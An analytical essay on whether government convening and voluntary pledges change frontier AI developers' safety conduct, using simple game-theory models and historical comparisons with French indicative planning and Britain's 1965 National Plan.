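# Whether government convening and voluntary pledges change what frontier AI developers do

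## What government convening is, and how its effect can be shown

Governments can change how private firms behave by passing laws, paying subsidies, buying only from firms that meet certain conditions, or steering credit through state banks. Convening is lighter than any of these. A government brings firms together to share information or make promises, without binding rules or money. French planners did this after 1946 with an indicative plan, a published set of national and industry targets that private firms were free to ignore. Governments later did it with technology foresight, in which experts and firms discuss and rank likely future technologies. Since 2023 governments have used convening with frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability then available. They mostly ask these developers for voluntary commitments, which are public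 promises that no law compels a firm to make or keep. It has long been hard to show whether convening leads firms to do anything they would not have done anyway.

On 3 December 2026 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia) met officials of the Trump administration and agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They add detail to a one-page accord from September, which has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). If all six companies have an auditor by January, the meeting may have been the cause, or most of them may have been going to hire one anyway.

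The distinction between convening and heavier tools matters because each heavier tool gives a firm a separate reason to act. A subsidized firm acts for the money, a supplier to keep its contract, a borrower to get a cheap loan, and a regulated firm to avoid a fine. A firm that has only attended a meeting leaves with some information, a guess about what its rivals will do, and a public promise that may embarrass it later.

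Pure cases of convening are rare, though. The White House gave the accord to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Commission can take companies to court. When the task force began work in October, it told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Because this combines convening with a threat, an observer would have to work out which of the two caused any compliance. The same problem arises with French planners who also controlled credit.

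### Two developers and a safety test

Whether a bare promise can work depends on what a firm gains by breaking it. Suppose two developers are each about to release a model, and each can either test it for dangerous behaviour first or skip the test and release it sooner. The table gives one developer's payoff, in whatever mix of profit, reputation and safety it cares about.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
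|---|---|---|
| **Test** | 4 | 0 |
| **Skip** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Everything turns on the lower left cell, the payoff to a developer that skips while its rival tests.

Suppose the payoff from skipping while the rival tests is 3. A developer that expects its rival to test does best by testing too, since 4 is more than 3. If it expects its rival to skip, it does best by skipping, since 2 is more than 0. Both outcomes are stable, and expectations alone decide which one the firms end up in. This is a coordination problem, in which each party wants to act if it expects the others to act. Game theorists call this version the Stag Hunt. If a developer thinks its rival will test with probability *p*, testing yields 4*p* on average and skipping yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so testing is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Two developers who each think the other is 60 percent likely to test will both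 skip, although both would prefer the outcome where both test. If a government meeting raises each estimate to 70 percent, both will test.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation, calls an announcement in this kind of game "self-committing". If the rival believes that a developer will test, the rival tests, and the developer then does best by testing as announced. But this works only if the rival believes the announcement, and a developer that secretly intends to skip would make the same one. It too wants its rival to test, because its payoff is then 3 rather than 2. An announcement alone may therefore not shift *p* very far, and a government that wants to shift it probably needs something more visible, such as money already spent or a test that others can watch.

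If the 3 is changed to a 5, skipping yields 5 instead of 4 against a rival that tests, and 2 instead of 0 against one that skips. Skipping is better whatever the rival does, so no value of *p* is high enough to make testing the better choice. Both developers skip and get 2 each when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking a promise even if the others keep it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defines it by two inequalities: each individual does better by defecting, yet everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Even a developer that fully trusts its rival's promise to test will skip, because it gets 5 instead of 4.

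The dilemma ends only if the payoffs change. A penalty of more than 1 for skipping lowers the payoff of 5 to below 4, which turns the game back into a coordination problem. A penalty of more than 2 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. The penalty can be lost customers as well as a court sanction.

Repetition can also lead both developers to test. Suppose they face the same choice with every new model, and each tests until it sees the other skip, after which it never tests again. A firm that skips gets 5 once and 2 from then on, while a firm that keeps testing gets 4 each time. If a firm values the next round's payoff at a fraction *d* of this round's, it has no reason to skip as long as *d* is at least one third, which is not demanding. But if the rival needs three rounds to notice, the firm that skips gets 5 three times, and *d* has to be at least about 0.69. *Cooperating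 against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the same result with a much richer model: when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, mutual restraint is harder to sustain. So a government that cannot punish anyone may still help by making conduct visible sooner.

### Which game AI developers are in

Economists disagree about this, and the answer may depend on how dangerous the AI models are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of play from which neither firm wants to depart. At intermediate risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and at high risk, holding back is the only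 one. A meeting therefore has most to offer at intermediate risk, because at low risk the firms would break a promise that nothing enforces, and at high risk they would hold back without being asked.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic, concluding that the September accord would not slow the race because each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. In Gan's model, three developers compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would extend that to 69 months. If one developer alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. The figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates.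 More importantly, each developer chooses only once what share of its computing power goes into research, so it cannot respond if a rival later speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, the prospect of such retaliation is one of the things that can hold firms to a slower pace. Gan's assumption of a single, fixed choice probably explains much of the difference between the two papers.

An older model, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), makes the role of punishment explicit. Its developers copy whoever is doing best. At some levels of disaster risk, this copying leads most of them to skip precautions even though everyone would be better off taking them. If skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast, the paper's formulas put those levels between about 33 and 78 percent. The paper explores a solution in which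 developers commit to each other in pairs and punish whoever breaks the commitment. A pledge made to a government with no penalty attached includes only the commitment.

A convenor that imposes no penalty could still try to make cooperation more likely. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, lists five conditions that favour cooperation between AI companies. In the two-developer game, high trust means a high *p*, a large shared gain from cooperating raises the 4, and a large shared loss from defecting lowers the 2. The other two conditions are that a lone cooperator loses little (the 0) and a lone defector gains little (the 3 or 5). Meetings act most directly on trust, but they might also reduce the lone tester's loss, for example if public credit for testing wins it some customers. In the version with a 3, raising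 the 0 to 1 lowers the confidence a developer needs from two thirds to one half. Askell and colleagues caution that this analysis assumes being first is worth at least a moderate amount, and that in many markets late entrants have done better.

### What a firm might change, from cheap to expensive

The payoffs also depend on what the firm has promised to do. These are the main kinds of conduct that a pledge could affect, roughly in order of cost:

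1. **Publishing a document.** This takes some staff time and a lawyer. A safety framework, in which a company describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, starts out as this and no more.
2. **Running a test.** Here the firm spends researchers' time and computing power, and possibly some weeks before release. It can keep the results to itself.
3. **Spending on security**, for instance to stop thieves from copying a model. The bill recurs every year, and customers rarely notice what they are getting for it.
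4. **Letting outsiders in.** An auditor or a government tester may find something embarrassing, and the firm loses some control over who hears about it.
5. **Costly restraint**, which means delaying, limiting or cancelling a profitable model for the sake of safety. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*, reported for the Associated Press.

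The order is not strict, since an auditor whom the company picks, pays and briefs can cost it much less than a serious security programme. Still, cost is a fair guide to which game the firms are in. If skipping a promised step saves almost nothing, the payoff to a firm that skips it alone stays near 3, and the promise has a decent chance of being kept. Restraint is at the other end. Askell and colleagues count among the costs of responsible development both the loss of a first-mover's advantage and the revenue from systems that a company decides not to build, and avoiding costs like those raises the payoff from 3 to 5. Convening should therefore produce documents far more easily than delays, so a large number of published documents is weak evidence that it can produce anything else.

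### Additionality, and four ways to get it wrong

Additionality is the part of an observed change that would not have happened without the programme. If six companies hire auditors after signing a pledge and four would have done so anyway, the pledge's additionality is two companies. Researchers cannot observe what the companies would have done without the pledge, so they have to infer it from what the same companies did before, what similar companies did without a pledge, or records of when and why a company made its decision.

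People who evaluate government programmes have faced this problem for decades. *Evaluation of national foresight activities* (2006), which draws on British, German and Hungarian programmes, recommends that evaluators look for "behavioural additionality", a change in how organisations work rather than in what they spend or produce. It also warns that foresight is one of several influences on policy and that nobody can fully evaluate it apart from its context. The same is true of AI pledges, and four errors are especially easy to make when evaluating them.

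Firms often promise what they already do. Such promises are easy to keep, so they produce high compliance without changing what the firms do. The remedy is to check whether the firm acted before or after it made the promise. OpenAI halted its rollout one day before the companies signed the September accord, so the halt cannot simply be attributed to the accord, even if the company knew what it was about to sign.

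The firms that sign a pledge are also the ones already willing to do what it asks. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly supported two California bills on AI auditing on 9 September, almost three weeks before the accord that promised outside audits. If signatories do more auditing than other companies, the difference may therefore only reflect an attitude they held before signing. The comparison can also understate a pledge's effect, because a pledge that works by changing what everyone expects may also change companies that never signed.

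Those two bills illustrate a further error, crediting a pledge with the effect of a law that is on its way. California's governor signed both the same day. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. The News International noted that the accord's two main demands, internal controls and outside auditors, also appear in draft state and federal rules. If a company hires an auditor in December 2026, an outside observer could not tell whether it was keeping its word to the White House, preparing for those rules, or hoping to head off stricter ones (a motive known as regulatory threat).

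Finally, researchers can measure only the conduct that firms disclose. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines AI developers' voluntary commitments and finds that the companies define the risks, choose the criteria and judge their own results, while outsiders see only what the companies decide to release. If a pledge leads a company to write up tests it was already running, its score on any outside checklist goes up although its conduct has not changed. Another company might double its security spending, keep the increase private for good reasons, and get no credit for it. The size and direction of the resulting error are unknown.

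## French indicative planning, 1946 to the 1970s

In January 1946 the French government merged several scattered offices into a General Planning Commissariat and put Jean Monnet, its chief negotiator in Washington, in charge. France needed American aid, and its mission in Washington wanted a more systematic statement of the government's intentions and needs. Kindleberger (1967), in *French Planning*, notes that the Commissariat wrote its first publication in English as well as French, with the US Congress in mind. French planning thus began, more or less, as a way to secure American aid. Because state money and shared targets were introduced together, economists have since found it hard to isolate the effect of the targets.

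The First Plan ran from 1947 to 1952 and concentrated on six sectors: coal, electricity, steel, cement, agricultural machinery and transport. The state already owned the coal mines, the electricity industry and the railways. A few firms dominated the other sectors, and they knew the state might nationalise them too. Steelmakers could get public capital to expand if they agreed to merge. Some of this capital came from "counterpart funds", the francs the government raised by selling goods it had received as American aid. Caldari (2024) writes in *Uncertainty and Planning* that the targets for the six sectors were binding, while those for other sectors were indicative. The First Plan therefore relied only partly on convening.

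The Second Plan (1954–57) extended planning to the whole economy. By then, according to Kindleberger, the threat of nationalisation had passed and the Commissariat had become an agency for forecasting and economising. The later plans are therefore a better test of what convening can do, although the state never gave up its other tools.

### From a growth rate to an industry target

By the Fourth Plan (1962–65), planning followed a regular procedure. Officials at the Commissariat and the Treasury first compared several growth rates for the whole economy, such as 3, 4.5 and 6 percent a year, and consulted the Economic and Social Council, an assembly of almost 200 interest-group representatives and intellectuals. The government then picked a rate and added instructions on matters such as housing or the balance of payments. For the Fourth Plan, the experts suggested 5 percent and the Council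 pushed for more. The target became 5.5 percent a year, or about 24 percent over four years.

The "modernisation commissions" did the detailed work. Pierre Massé, head of the Commissariat from 1959, describes them in *Le Plan ou l'Anti-hasard* (1965). There were 25, twenty for particular sectors and five for shared problems such as finance and manpower. Each had 30 to 50 unpaid members from the civil service, company managements, employers' associations and trade unions. Members seldom voted, because the aim was to reach a common view of an industry's future. Many commissions set up working parties, and the one for manufacturing had sixty. About 3,000 people served on the Fourth Plan by Kindleberger's count and 3,500 by Massé's, compared with 1,000 on the First. The Commissariat itself employed about 140 people and had no fund of its own to spend on industry.

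It is less clear how much the unions took part. Massé writes that all four large confederations sat on every commission. Kindleberger reports that labour refused to take part on any substantial scale, to keep its freedom of action.

Each commission worked out what its industry would have to produce in the plan's final year if the whole economy grew at the chosen rate, and how much capital and labour that would take. The commissions' first estimates did not match. For example, the carmakers might expect to use 2 million tonnes of steel and the builders 3 million, while the steel commission expected to sell them only 4 million. Closing that gap would mean building more steel capacity, importing steel, or making fewer cars and buildings. Statisticians looked for such gaps with the national accounts and an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other. They sent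 the figures back and forth between the commissions and the Commissariat until the totals agreed. The whole process took at least three years. Parliament then voted on the plan, except for the First and Third Plans, which the government adopted by administrative order.

The finished plan set targets for industries and almost never for companies. Massé considered this essential because he believed that freedom and risk entered at the step from the industry to the firm. As a result, a manager usually could not look up what his own company should do. A steelmaker who read that French steel output should rise by a quarter still had to guess which company would build the new mill.

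### Market research for a whole country

Massé based his case for this work on a gap in the price system. The current price of steel reflects what current buyers will pay, but a mill that opens in four years has to sell to buyers who are not yet bidding. The government's report on the options for the Fifth Plan, quoted in *Recent Trends in French Planning* (Deleau and Malgrange, 1975), observed that no market lets anyone negotiate the price of steel or transistors fifteen years ahead. Firms do their own market studies instead, but each study depends on what other firms will do, and their separate investment plans may contradict one another. Massé proposed a single joint market study for the whole country, and he called the Plan a "réducteur d'incertitude" (reducer of uncertainty).

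The need for planning was most obvious just after the war. According to *Economic Planning under Capitalism* (Cardim de Carvalho, 2019), Monnet's problem was that nobody could sensibly commit to a large investment without some idea of future demand, or of whether materials, equipment and energy would be available.

An example shows how shared information could change what firms do. A steel firm is considering building a mill, and a carmaker that would buy its steel is considering building a factory. Each project costs 10. If both firms build, each gets back 14, a profit of 4. A firm that builds alone gets back only 6, a loss of 4, because the mill lacks a customer or the factory lacks steel. A firm that doesn't build gains and loses nothing.

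If the steel firm puts the chance that the carmaker will invest at *p*, its expected profit from investing is 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. The carmaker's calculation is the same. If each puts the other's chance of investing at 0.4, each expects to lose 0.8 by investing, so neither builds, and both miss a profit they could have made. Suppose the planners then bring the two firms together, and each leaves with an estimate of 0.6. Each now expects a profit of 0.8, so both build, although nobody has paid or ordered them to.

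This is a coordination problem like the milder version of the game between two AI developers, and the planners again have to change both firms' beliefs. If the steel firm's belief rises to 0.6 while the carmaker's stays at 0.4, the steel firm builds alone and loses 4. A later theoretical paper, *Economic planning for market economies* (1985), supports the general idea with a model of a whole economy that can settle at any of a continuous range of equilibria. In that model, an indicative plan can influence expectations, and the government and the private sector each know things that the other does not.

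But Massé wrote that the Plan should express what was desirable as well as what was probable. That is a reasonable aim for a government, but it gives firms grounds to discount the Plan's estimates. If officials who plainly want the steel firm to invest give it an estimate of 0.6, the firm may mark that down to 0.5, where investing only breaks even.

### Many futures, and reasons to mislead

The British economist James Meade gave the theory a stricter form in *The Theory of Indicative Planning* (1970). His benchmark was a complete set of forward markets, in which people sign contracts today to deliver goods later at a fixed price. With such markets, a steel firm would not need to guess whether a carmaker would buy its steel. Forward markets hardly exist outside a few commodities and currencies, so a government might instead ask everyone what they expect to buy and sell, and adjust the answers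 until supply matches demand. Yoshimura, in a Japanese introduction to Meade's book, explains that modern industry would need such a supplement because large-scale production leaves markets with only a few sellers, and because firms increasingly affect one another in ways that market prices do not reflect.

The planning exercise can fully replace forward markets only if everyone who matters takes part and answers honestly, and no outside event upsets the result. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Asking firms what they intend can reduce uncertainty about each other's plans, but it cannot reveal whether there will be a war, an invention or a recession abroad. At best, planners can prepare a separate plan for each possible course of events, and the number of plans soon becomes unmanageable. Just ten events that may or may not happen produce 1,024 possible futures.

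Massé discusses the economist Gérard Debreu's way of handling uncertainty, which treats a raincoat in wet weather and a raincoat in dry weather as two goods with two prices. He objects that such a market would ask an overwhelming amount of foresight from ordinary people. French planners mostly worked out one main projection and often had to revise it when events went against them. Massé described a programme of any length as written partly in ink and partly in pencil. A devaluation and an austerity programme forced planners to revise the Third Plan (1958–61) within two years. During the Fourth Plan, the end of the Algerian war brought a sudden wave of repatriates, whose spending added to inflation. The government responded with a Stabilisation Plan in September 1963. According to Caldari, this forced it to give up many of the Fourth Plan's objectives, especially the social ones.

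Even if the future is simple, firms may have reason to misreport their plans. Suppose the carmaker has decided not to build its factory but would still gain a little from the steel firm's new mill, because extra capacity would make steel cheaper. It then has an incentive to tell the steel commission that it intends to expand, since it loses nothing by lying and the steel firm bears the loss. Rival steelmakers may exaggerate for a different reason, which is that announcing a big new mill may deter the others from building theirs. A planner who adds up such answers gets a consistent table of figures that nobody intends to act on. Repeated dealings could do little to deter such lies, since the plans came four or five years apart.

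### Credit and the threat of nationalisation

A French firm around 1950 had to consider the state's power over investment and prices as well as its suppliers' intentions. The state's share of gross investment peaked at half. It owned the major commercial banks and insurance companies and handled much of the nation's savings. Private capital markets worked poorly, so a firm that wanted to expand had to use its own profits or ask for public money. The state also controlled prices and could offer tax relief. Sometimes a firm and two ministries exchanged letters stating what the firm intended to invest and what the ministries would do for it in return. Caldari recounts that Vera Lutz, an economist who wrote two critical books on French planning, called these tools "sticks" and "carrots".

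The steel example shows why such tools make the effect of information so hard to see. Suppose the state offers a cheap loan worth 1 to any firm that invests. A firm now gains 5 if both invest and loses only 3 if it invests alone, so it invests whenever *p* is above 0.375. Two firms that each put the other's chance of investing at 0.4 will now both invest, even without a plan. The threshold also falls to 0.375 if, instead of being offered a loan, a firm expects to lose 1 by staying idle because the government might take it over.

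Massé concedes that money was one reason people came to the meetings. The Commissariat had no money of its own, but it had contacts at the Ministry of Finance. Industries and government departments kept asking for new commissions, and he attributes this partly to a hope that the Commissariat would plead their case there.

State ownership gave the government less influence over companies than one might expect. Kindleberger found that some nationalised companies were more protective of their independence than private ones, and he cites the view that the threat of nationalisation was more effective than nationalisation itself. The government itself did not always follow the plan. Early versions of the Fourth Plan made no provision for France's nuclear deterrent, and the government overruled the Commissariat when it preferred a cheaper Alpine tunnel to the one under Mont Blanc.

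Industry came to depend less on state finance during the 1950s. Public funds and bank credit paid for 61 percent of gross investment in the steel industry under the First Plan but only 11 percent under the Third, by which time profits and the private capital market had recovered. This change comes close to a natural experiment, because the meetings and forecasts continued, with better statistics, while the money behind them shrank. If the planners had influenced firms mainly through information, their influence should have held steady or grown. Kindleberger judges that it declined somewhat between 1958 and the inflation of 1963–64, when profits came under pressure and firms again needed outside capital. This is an assessment rather than a measurement, and other things also changed in those years, but it suggests that much of the planners' influence had come from credit.

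### Targets, outcomes and the missing comparison

Massé gives the targets for national production and what became of them up to 1963, when the Fourth Plan was half over.

| Plan | Target for the whole plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 1954–57 | 25% growth | 30% growth; industry, without construction, grew 46% against a target of 30% |
| Third, 1958–61 | 20% growth | Reached about six months late |
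| Fourth, 1962–65 | 24% growth | Roughly on course after two years, with more consumption and less business investment than planned |

The planners made large errors that don't show in the totals, which look respectable. France met four-year targets in the Second Plan within two years, and the boom drew in so many imports that by 1957 the country had almost no foreign reserves. Under the Third Plan, the planners expected that restoring the balance of payments would take six years, but the devaluation and budget cuts of December 1958 did it in nine months. The Plan was a weak tool for correcting the balance of payments compared with the exchange rate and the budget, whatever it contributed to French growth.

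An accurate target would not by itself show that planners had persuaded firms to meet it, because they might have forecast well or the state might have paid for the result. In a published comment on Kindleberger's paper, the economist Stanislaw Wellisz describes an attempt by Armand Van Nimmen to separate these explanations. Van Nimmen first found that the figures for 1963 implied by the Fourth Plan were closer to the actual results than three mechanical forecasts, one of which scaled up every sector in line with national output. He then ranked sixteen sectors by how closely they had fulfilled the Plan and by how they paid for their investment. Sectors that relied more on government funds followed the Plan more closely (rank correlation 0.64), and those that financed more of their own investment followed it less closely (−0.59). Both correlations were statistically significant at the 5 percent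 level.

These correlations are the best quantitative evidence on the question, and they suggest that money brought outcomes closer to the plan. Van Nimmen found no significant link between how well forecasters in other European countries had predicted a sector and that sector's record under the French Plan. This is evidence against the explanation that state-funded sectors, such as electricity, are simply easier to forecast. Kindleberger raises a stronger objection when he remarks that the calculations of the public corporations had, to some extent, become those of the plans. Where that happened, a close fit between plan and outcome may only mean that planners wrote down what the company was going to do anyway. The sample is also small, with only sixteen sectors.

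The larger claim, that planning explains France's rapid post-war growth, is weaker still. The economic historian Angus Maddison held that the government's management of demand produced the growth and that planning had little or nothing to do with it. Wellisz pointed out that West Germany and Italy had similar "economic miracles" with different institutions. Kindleberger gave the planners high marks for growth in general but concluded that nobody could establish the cause. France had started far behind the technical frontier, so it could grow by copying existing techniques. Massé's own figures fit that explanation. Between 1949 and 1959 the working population slipped from 18.86 to 18.54 million, so growth came entirely from higher output per worker. Planners could encourage companies to modernise, but companies could have adopted most of the techniques without a plan.

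### Expansion was easier to encourage than restraint

During the Second Plan, the Commissariat tried to hold back expansion in steel, and it was later cautious about cars. Some planners feared that industries would build capacity they could not use. Kindleberger found that businessmen ignored the planners' attempts to slow expansion in some fields and did not seem to have suffered for it.

Part of the explanation is financial. A state that rations credit can stop a firm that has to borrow, but it has much less power over one that funds its growth from its own profits, as the carmakers did. Planners are most likely to want to slow down these self-funded firms.

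Firms' incentives also change when planners ask for restraint. The steel firm and the carmaker in the example want each other to invest, so good news about one encourages the other. But when one of two rival carmakers holds back, it leaves customers for the other, so the more firmly a carmaker believes that its rival will obey the Plan, the stronger its reason to disobey and expand. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and better information may even make restraint less likely. The Plan also set targets for whole industries, so it asked no particular firm to hold back.

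Firms in the same industry have long been willing to discuss the kind of restraint that raises prices. Wellisz warned that the commissions gave businesses a chance to make exclusive arrangements and monopolise markets. The public may therefore not have benefited where a commission did get rivals to hold back. Kindleberger cites two specialists on French planning, John Sheahan and S. Wickham, who saw competition from imports as the main protection against such arrangements. If steelmakers had agreed in committee to build less, customers could have bought steel abroad.

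The evidence on restraint is fairly thin. It comes from a handful of industries, and Kindleberger does not count how many firms complied with requests to slow down. The planners may also have been wrong about demand, in which case the firms were right to ignore them. Under the First Plan, the planners underestimated demand for electricity, which should be among the easiest to forecast. Still, the pattern fits the firms' incentives, and none of the accounts cited here describes a profitable private industry that gave up growth because the planners had asked it to.

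### Who knew the figures, and why the planners gave up

The Plan could work by informing firms only if they knew what was in it. Jean-Jacques Carré, Paul Dubois and Edmond Malinvaud, French economists who studied the country's post-war growth, found that only very big firms knew the Plan's detailed projections of physical output, according to Deleau and Malgrange. This weakens the idea that the Plan served as a market study for the whole nation, though perhaps without refuting it. In steel or cement, a few big companies made most of the investment decisions, and their managers could sit on the commissions and hear the figures at first hand. A small machine shop that supplied them probably still had to guess. Even the big companies that knew the projections did not necessarily act on them.

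Foreign trade also weakened the theory. John McArthur and Bruce Scott, who published a study of French industrial planning in 1969, questioned the use of detailed physical balances in an open economy, where buyers and sellers can switch between French and foreign markets according to price. In the steel example, suppose the steel firm can sell abroad if the French carmaker does not build its factory, and that it then gets back 12 instead of 6. It makes a profit of at least 2 whatever the carmaker decides, so it no longer needs the planners to tell it what the carmaker intends. It needs a forecast of foreign prices instead, and French firms and planners could not settle those prices by meeting in Paris. The European Common Market, which France had joined, began to lower tariffs at the end of the 1950s, just as the Plan's methods were reaching their most elaborate form.

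With the Sixth Plan (1971–75), the planners stopped trying to coordinate the decisions of private firms through a general market study. Deleau and Malgrange describe the change as a move from a "Plan of the Nation" towards a "Plan of the Government", which mainly guided the state's own policy and investment. The planners now did much of their forecasting with a computer model of 2,000 equations. It divided the economy into only seven branches and put nearly all of manufacturing into one, so a steel firm could have learned little from it about its own customers. The government also became less willing to bind itself. Under the Fifth Plan, it had set alarm signals that were supposed to trigger corrective measures, for instance if French inflation ran more than one percentage point above that of other countries for three months. In the Sixth, it replaced them with indicators that did not call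 for any automatic response.

About 3,000 people still took part in preparing the Sixth Plan, although the government no longer expected its committees to coordinate private investment. The committees had other uses, such as letting officials test how employers and unions would react to a policy. High participation evidently did not show that the committees were changing what companies built.

Estrin and Holmes (1983), in *French Planning and Industrial Policy*, also date the decline to these years, judging planning's contribution to French industry highly significant until the mid-1960s and smaller afterwards. They blame the difficulty of regulating every part of a complex industrial economy at once, and the planners' loss of their place in the traditional French elite. On this account, the Plan lost both economic usefulness and political backing, and either loss might have been enough to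 end it in its old form.

### How much the information did

Massé defended the Plan less for its published numbers than for the experience of producing them. Monnet had believed that people who drew up a plan together would treat it as their own, so the government would not need to pressure them afterwards, and Massé thought events had proved Monnet right. He added that a consistent plan attracted firms because each could expect to find suppliers and customers in the right quantities if the others followed it too. He also listed the state's influence over about half of all investment among the reasons firms carried out a plan that nobody could enforce.

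His best anecdote comes from his earlier job as director of equipment at the power company Électricité de France. His colleagues were shocked when the First Plan set a target of 39.5 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, since consumption in the best pre-war year had not passed 21 billion. He writes that such an ambition would have met with paralysing scepticism without the coordinated effort that the Plan announced. By the mid-1960s consumption was more than double the target. The story is a plausible account of how a shared target can change what people think possible. But Électricité de France belonged to the state, electricity was one of the sectors with a binding target, and American aid helped pay for the expansion, so a private firm that raised its own money would have been a better example.

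Kindleberger doubted much of the theory, but he thought the meetings had a powerful effect in spreading a faith that growth was coming, more so than in any other way, and he compared them to "a revivalist prayer meeting". French businessmen had learned caution during the depression of the 1930s, and many needed convincing that they could sell what larger factories produced. Van Nimmen's test would not detect a general rise in confidence of this kind. If the planners made all sixteen sectors more optimistic by the same amount, the ranking of the sectors would not change, so the correlations would not show the effect. A comparison with other countries is more likely to reveal it, and there the French record does not stand out from the German or the Italian. French industry may have started from deeper pessimism and needed the help, but nobody has shown that it did.

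Most of the visible compliance with the plans probably came from state credit and state investment. The sectors that relied on public money followed the Plan most closely, and the planners' influence weakened when firms could finance themselves. The effect of the threat of nationalisation is harder to assess, because the threat applied mainly under the First Plan, to some of the same industries that were receiving public capital, and no one has found a way to separate the two effects. The threat cannot explain much after about 1953, since it had faded by then and industry still grew faster than the planners had asked.

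Information and raised expectations probably had some effect by themselves, especially in heavy industry before the mid-1960s, where a few large firms depended on one another's investments and had little access to foreign markets. The Plan probably led these firms to expand more than they otherwise would have, and probably had little effect elsewhere. Its effect was limited to expansion, which most of the firms had their own reasons to want. British ministers who set out to copy the French method in the early 1960s were mainly interested in the growth rate.

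## Britain's National Plan and Japanese administrative guidance, 1960 to 1990

In February 1962 Selwyn Lloyd, the British Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that he had found most of the members for a new National Economic Development Council. It would bring together three ministers and seventeen others, including the managing directors of Boots and Dunlop (Hansard, 1962). Lloyd wanted the council to study what was holding back growth and to base the study on a single growth rate. By April, before Britain's planners had studied British industry, he had a rate in mind. He cited the collective target of just over 4 percent a year that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had agreed in Paris (Hansard, 1962).

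A Labour government took office in October 1964 and gave the planning work to a new Department of Economic Affairs under George Brown. The department published its National Plan on 16 September 1965, with a target of 25 percent growth between 1964 and 1970. John Brunner, a former Treasury economist, guesses in *The Plan that failed* (1967) that the 4 percent annual target had been discredited and something nearer 3.5 percent sounded uninspiring, so officials looked for a rounder number over a longer period. Growth of 3.8 percent a year compounds to 25 percent in six years.

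Britain copied the French procedure but not the French state's control over credit. Apart from its powers over where firms could build, the government had almost no means of making a private company follow the Plan. Brunner found only two other sanctions under discussion: development contracts, and state-owned firms that would compete with uncooperative industries. Ministers threatened to legislate if voluntary restraint on wages and prices failed, but the threat did not extend to investment. Britain is therefore a cleaner test than France of whether a shared forecast can lead firms to expand.

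### Forecasts that began with the answer

In early 1965 almost every sizeable British firm filled in a long questionnaire from Brown's department, forecasting its own output, investment and employment up to 1970. The questionnaire closely resembled the French one. An accompanying memorandum told industry to assume that national output would rise by a quarter, that exports would have to grow up to twice as fast as in the past, and that the labour force would grow by only 1.5 percent.

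The circularity is easiest to see in an industry whose sales normally move with the whole economy. A haulage company told to assume 25 percent economic growth will forecast about 25 percent more freight. If the memorandum had said 15 percent, the company would have forecast about 15 percent. When the department adds up such answers, it gets back its own assumption, which now appears to have industry's backing. Commercial Motor's *National Plan Forecasts 26 p.1* (1965) reported that the published Plan forecast a rise of about 25 percent in demand for freight transport, in line with national output.

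Terence Higgins, a Conservative MP, asked Brown in November 1965 why the questionnaire had not asked businessmen whether their figures were feasible. Brown replied that it had, because it told them to take account of difficulties they were likely to meet in reaching the estimated output (Hansard 1965). His answer was fair for firms that could not find enough skilled workers, since they had a place to say so, but many firms had difficulty finding customers. Brunner points out that shipbuilders and cotton mills could have produced much more immediately if there had been demand.

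Even a careful firm could not easily turn national growth into a forecast of its own sales. Real national income rose by 15 or 16 percent in both 1951–57 and 1957–63, yet consumer spending on cars rose by 260 percent in the first period and 144 percent in the second. Firms also needed to know about exchange rates, tariffs, taxes and whether Britain would join the Common Market. The memorandum covered none of these, although they depended largely on the government.

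Firms also had a reason to exaggerate. A manager who expected to lose market share was unlikely to admit it on a form if others in his industry might learn what he had written. Suppose five firms each have a fifth of a market that will grow from 100 to 125. If each forecasts that its share will rise to 22 percent, each reports future sales of 27.5. The总 total is 137.5, so planners would see growth of 37.5 percent in a market that will grow by 25 percent. The form had no question about how confident firms were, so officials could not distinguish definite plans from hopes.

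Brown nevertheless told the Commons on 3 November 1965 that discussions with industry had left no doubt that the target was feasible (Hansard, 1965). He argued that the Plan would give industries "a picture of each other's intentions" and so help them to plan ahead, which was close to the French theory of a joint market study. The picture was poor, for the reasons above, but firms might still have acted on it if they had believed that growth was coming.

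### July 1966

That belief depended on the government as much as on other firms. Britain had a fixed exchange rate and a large balance of payments deficit, and the new ministers had decided in October 1964 not to devalue the pound. Bad trade figures could set off a run on the currency. O'Hara (2022), in *The fall and rise of Harold Wilson*, explains that with the exchange rate fixed, the government had to cut demand at home. It did so in July 1965, two months before it published a plan for faster growth, and again a year later.

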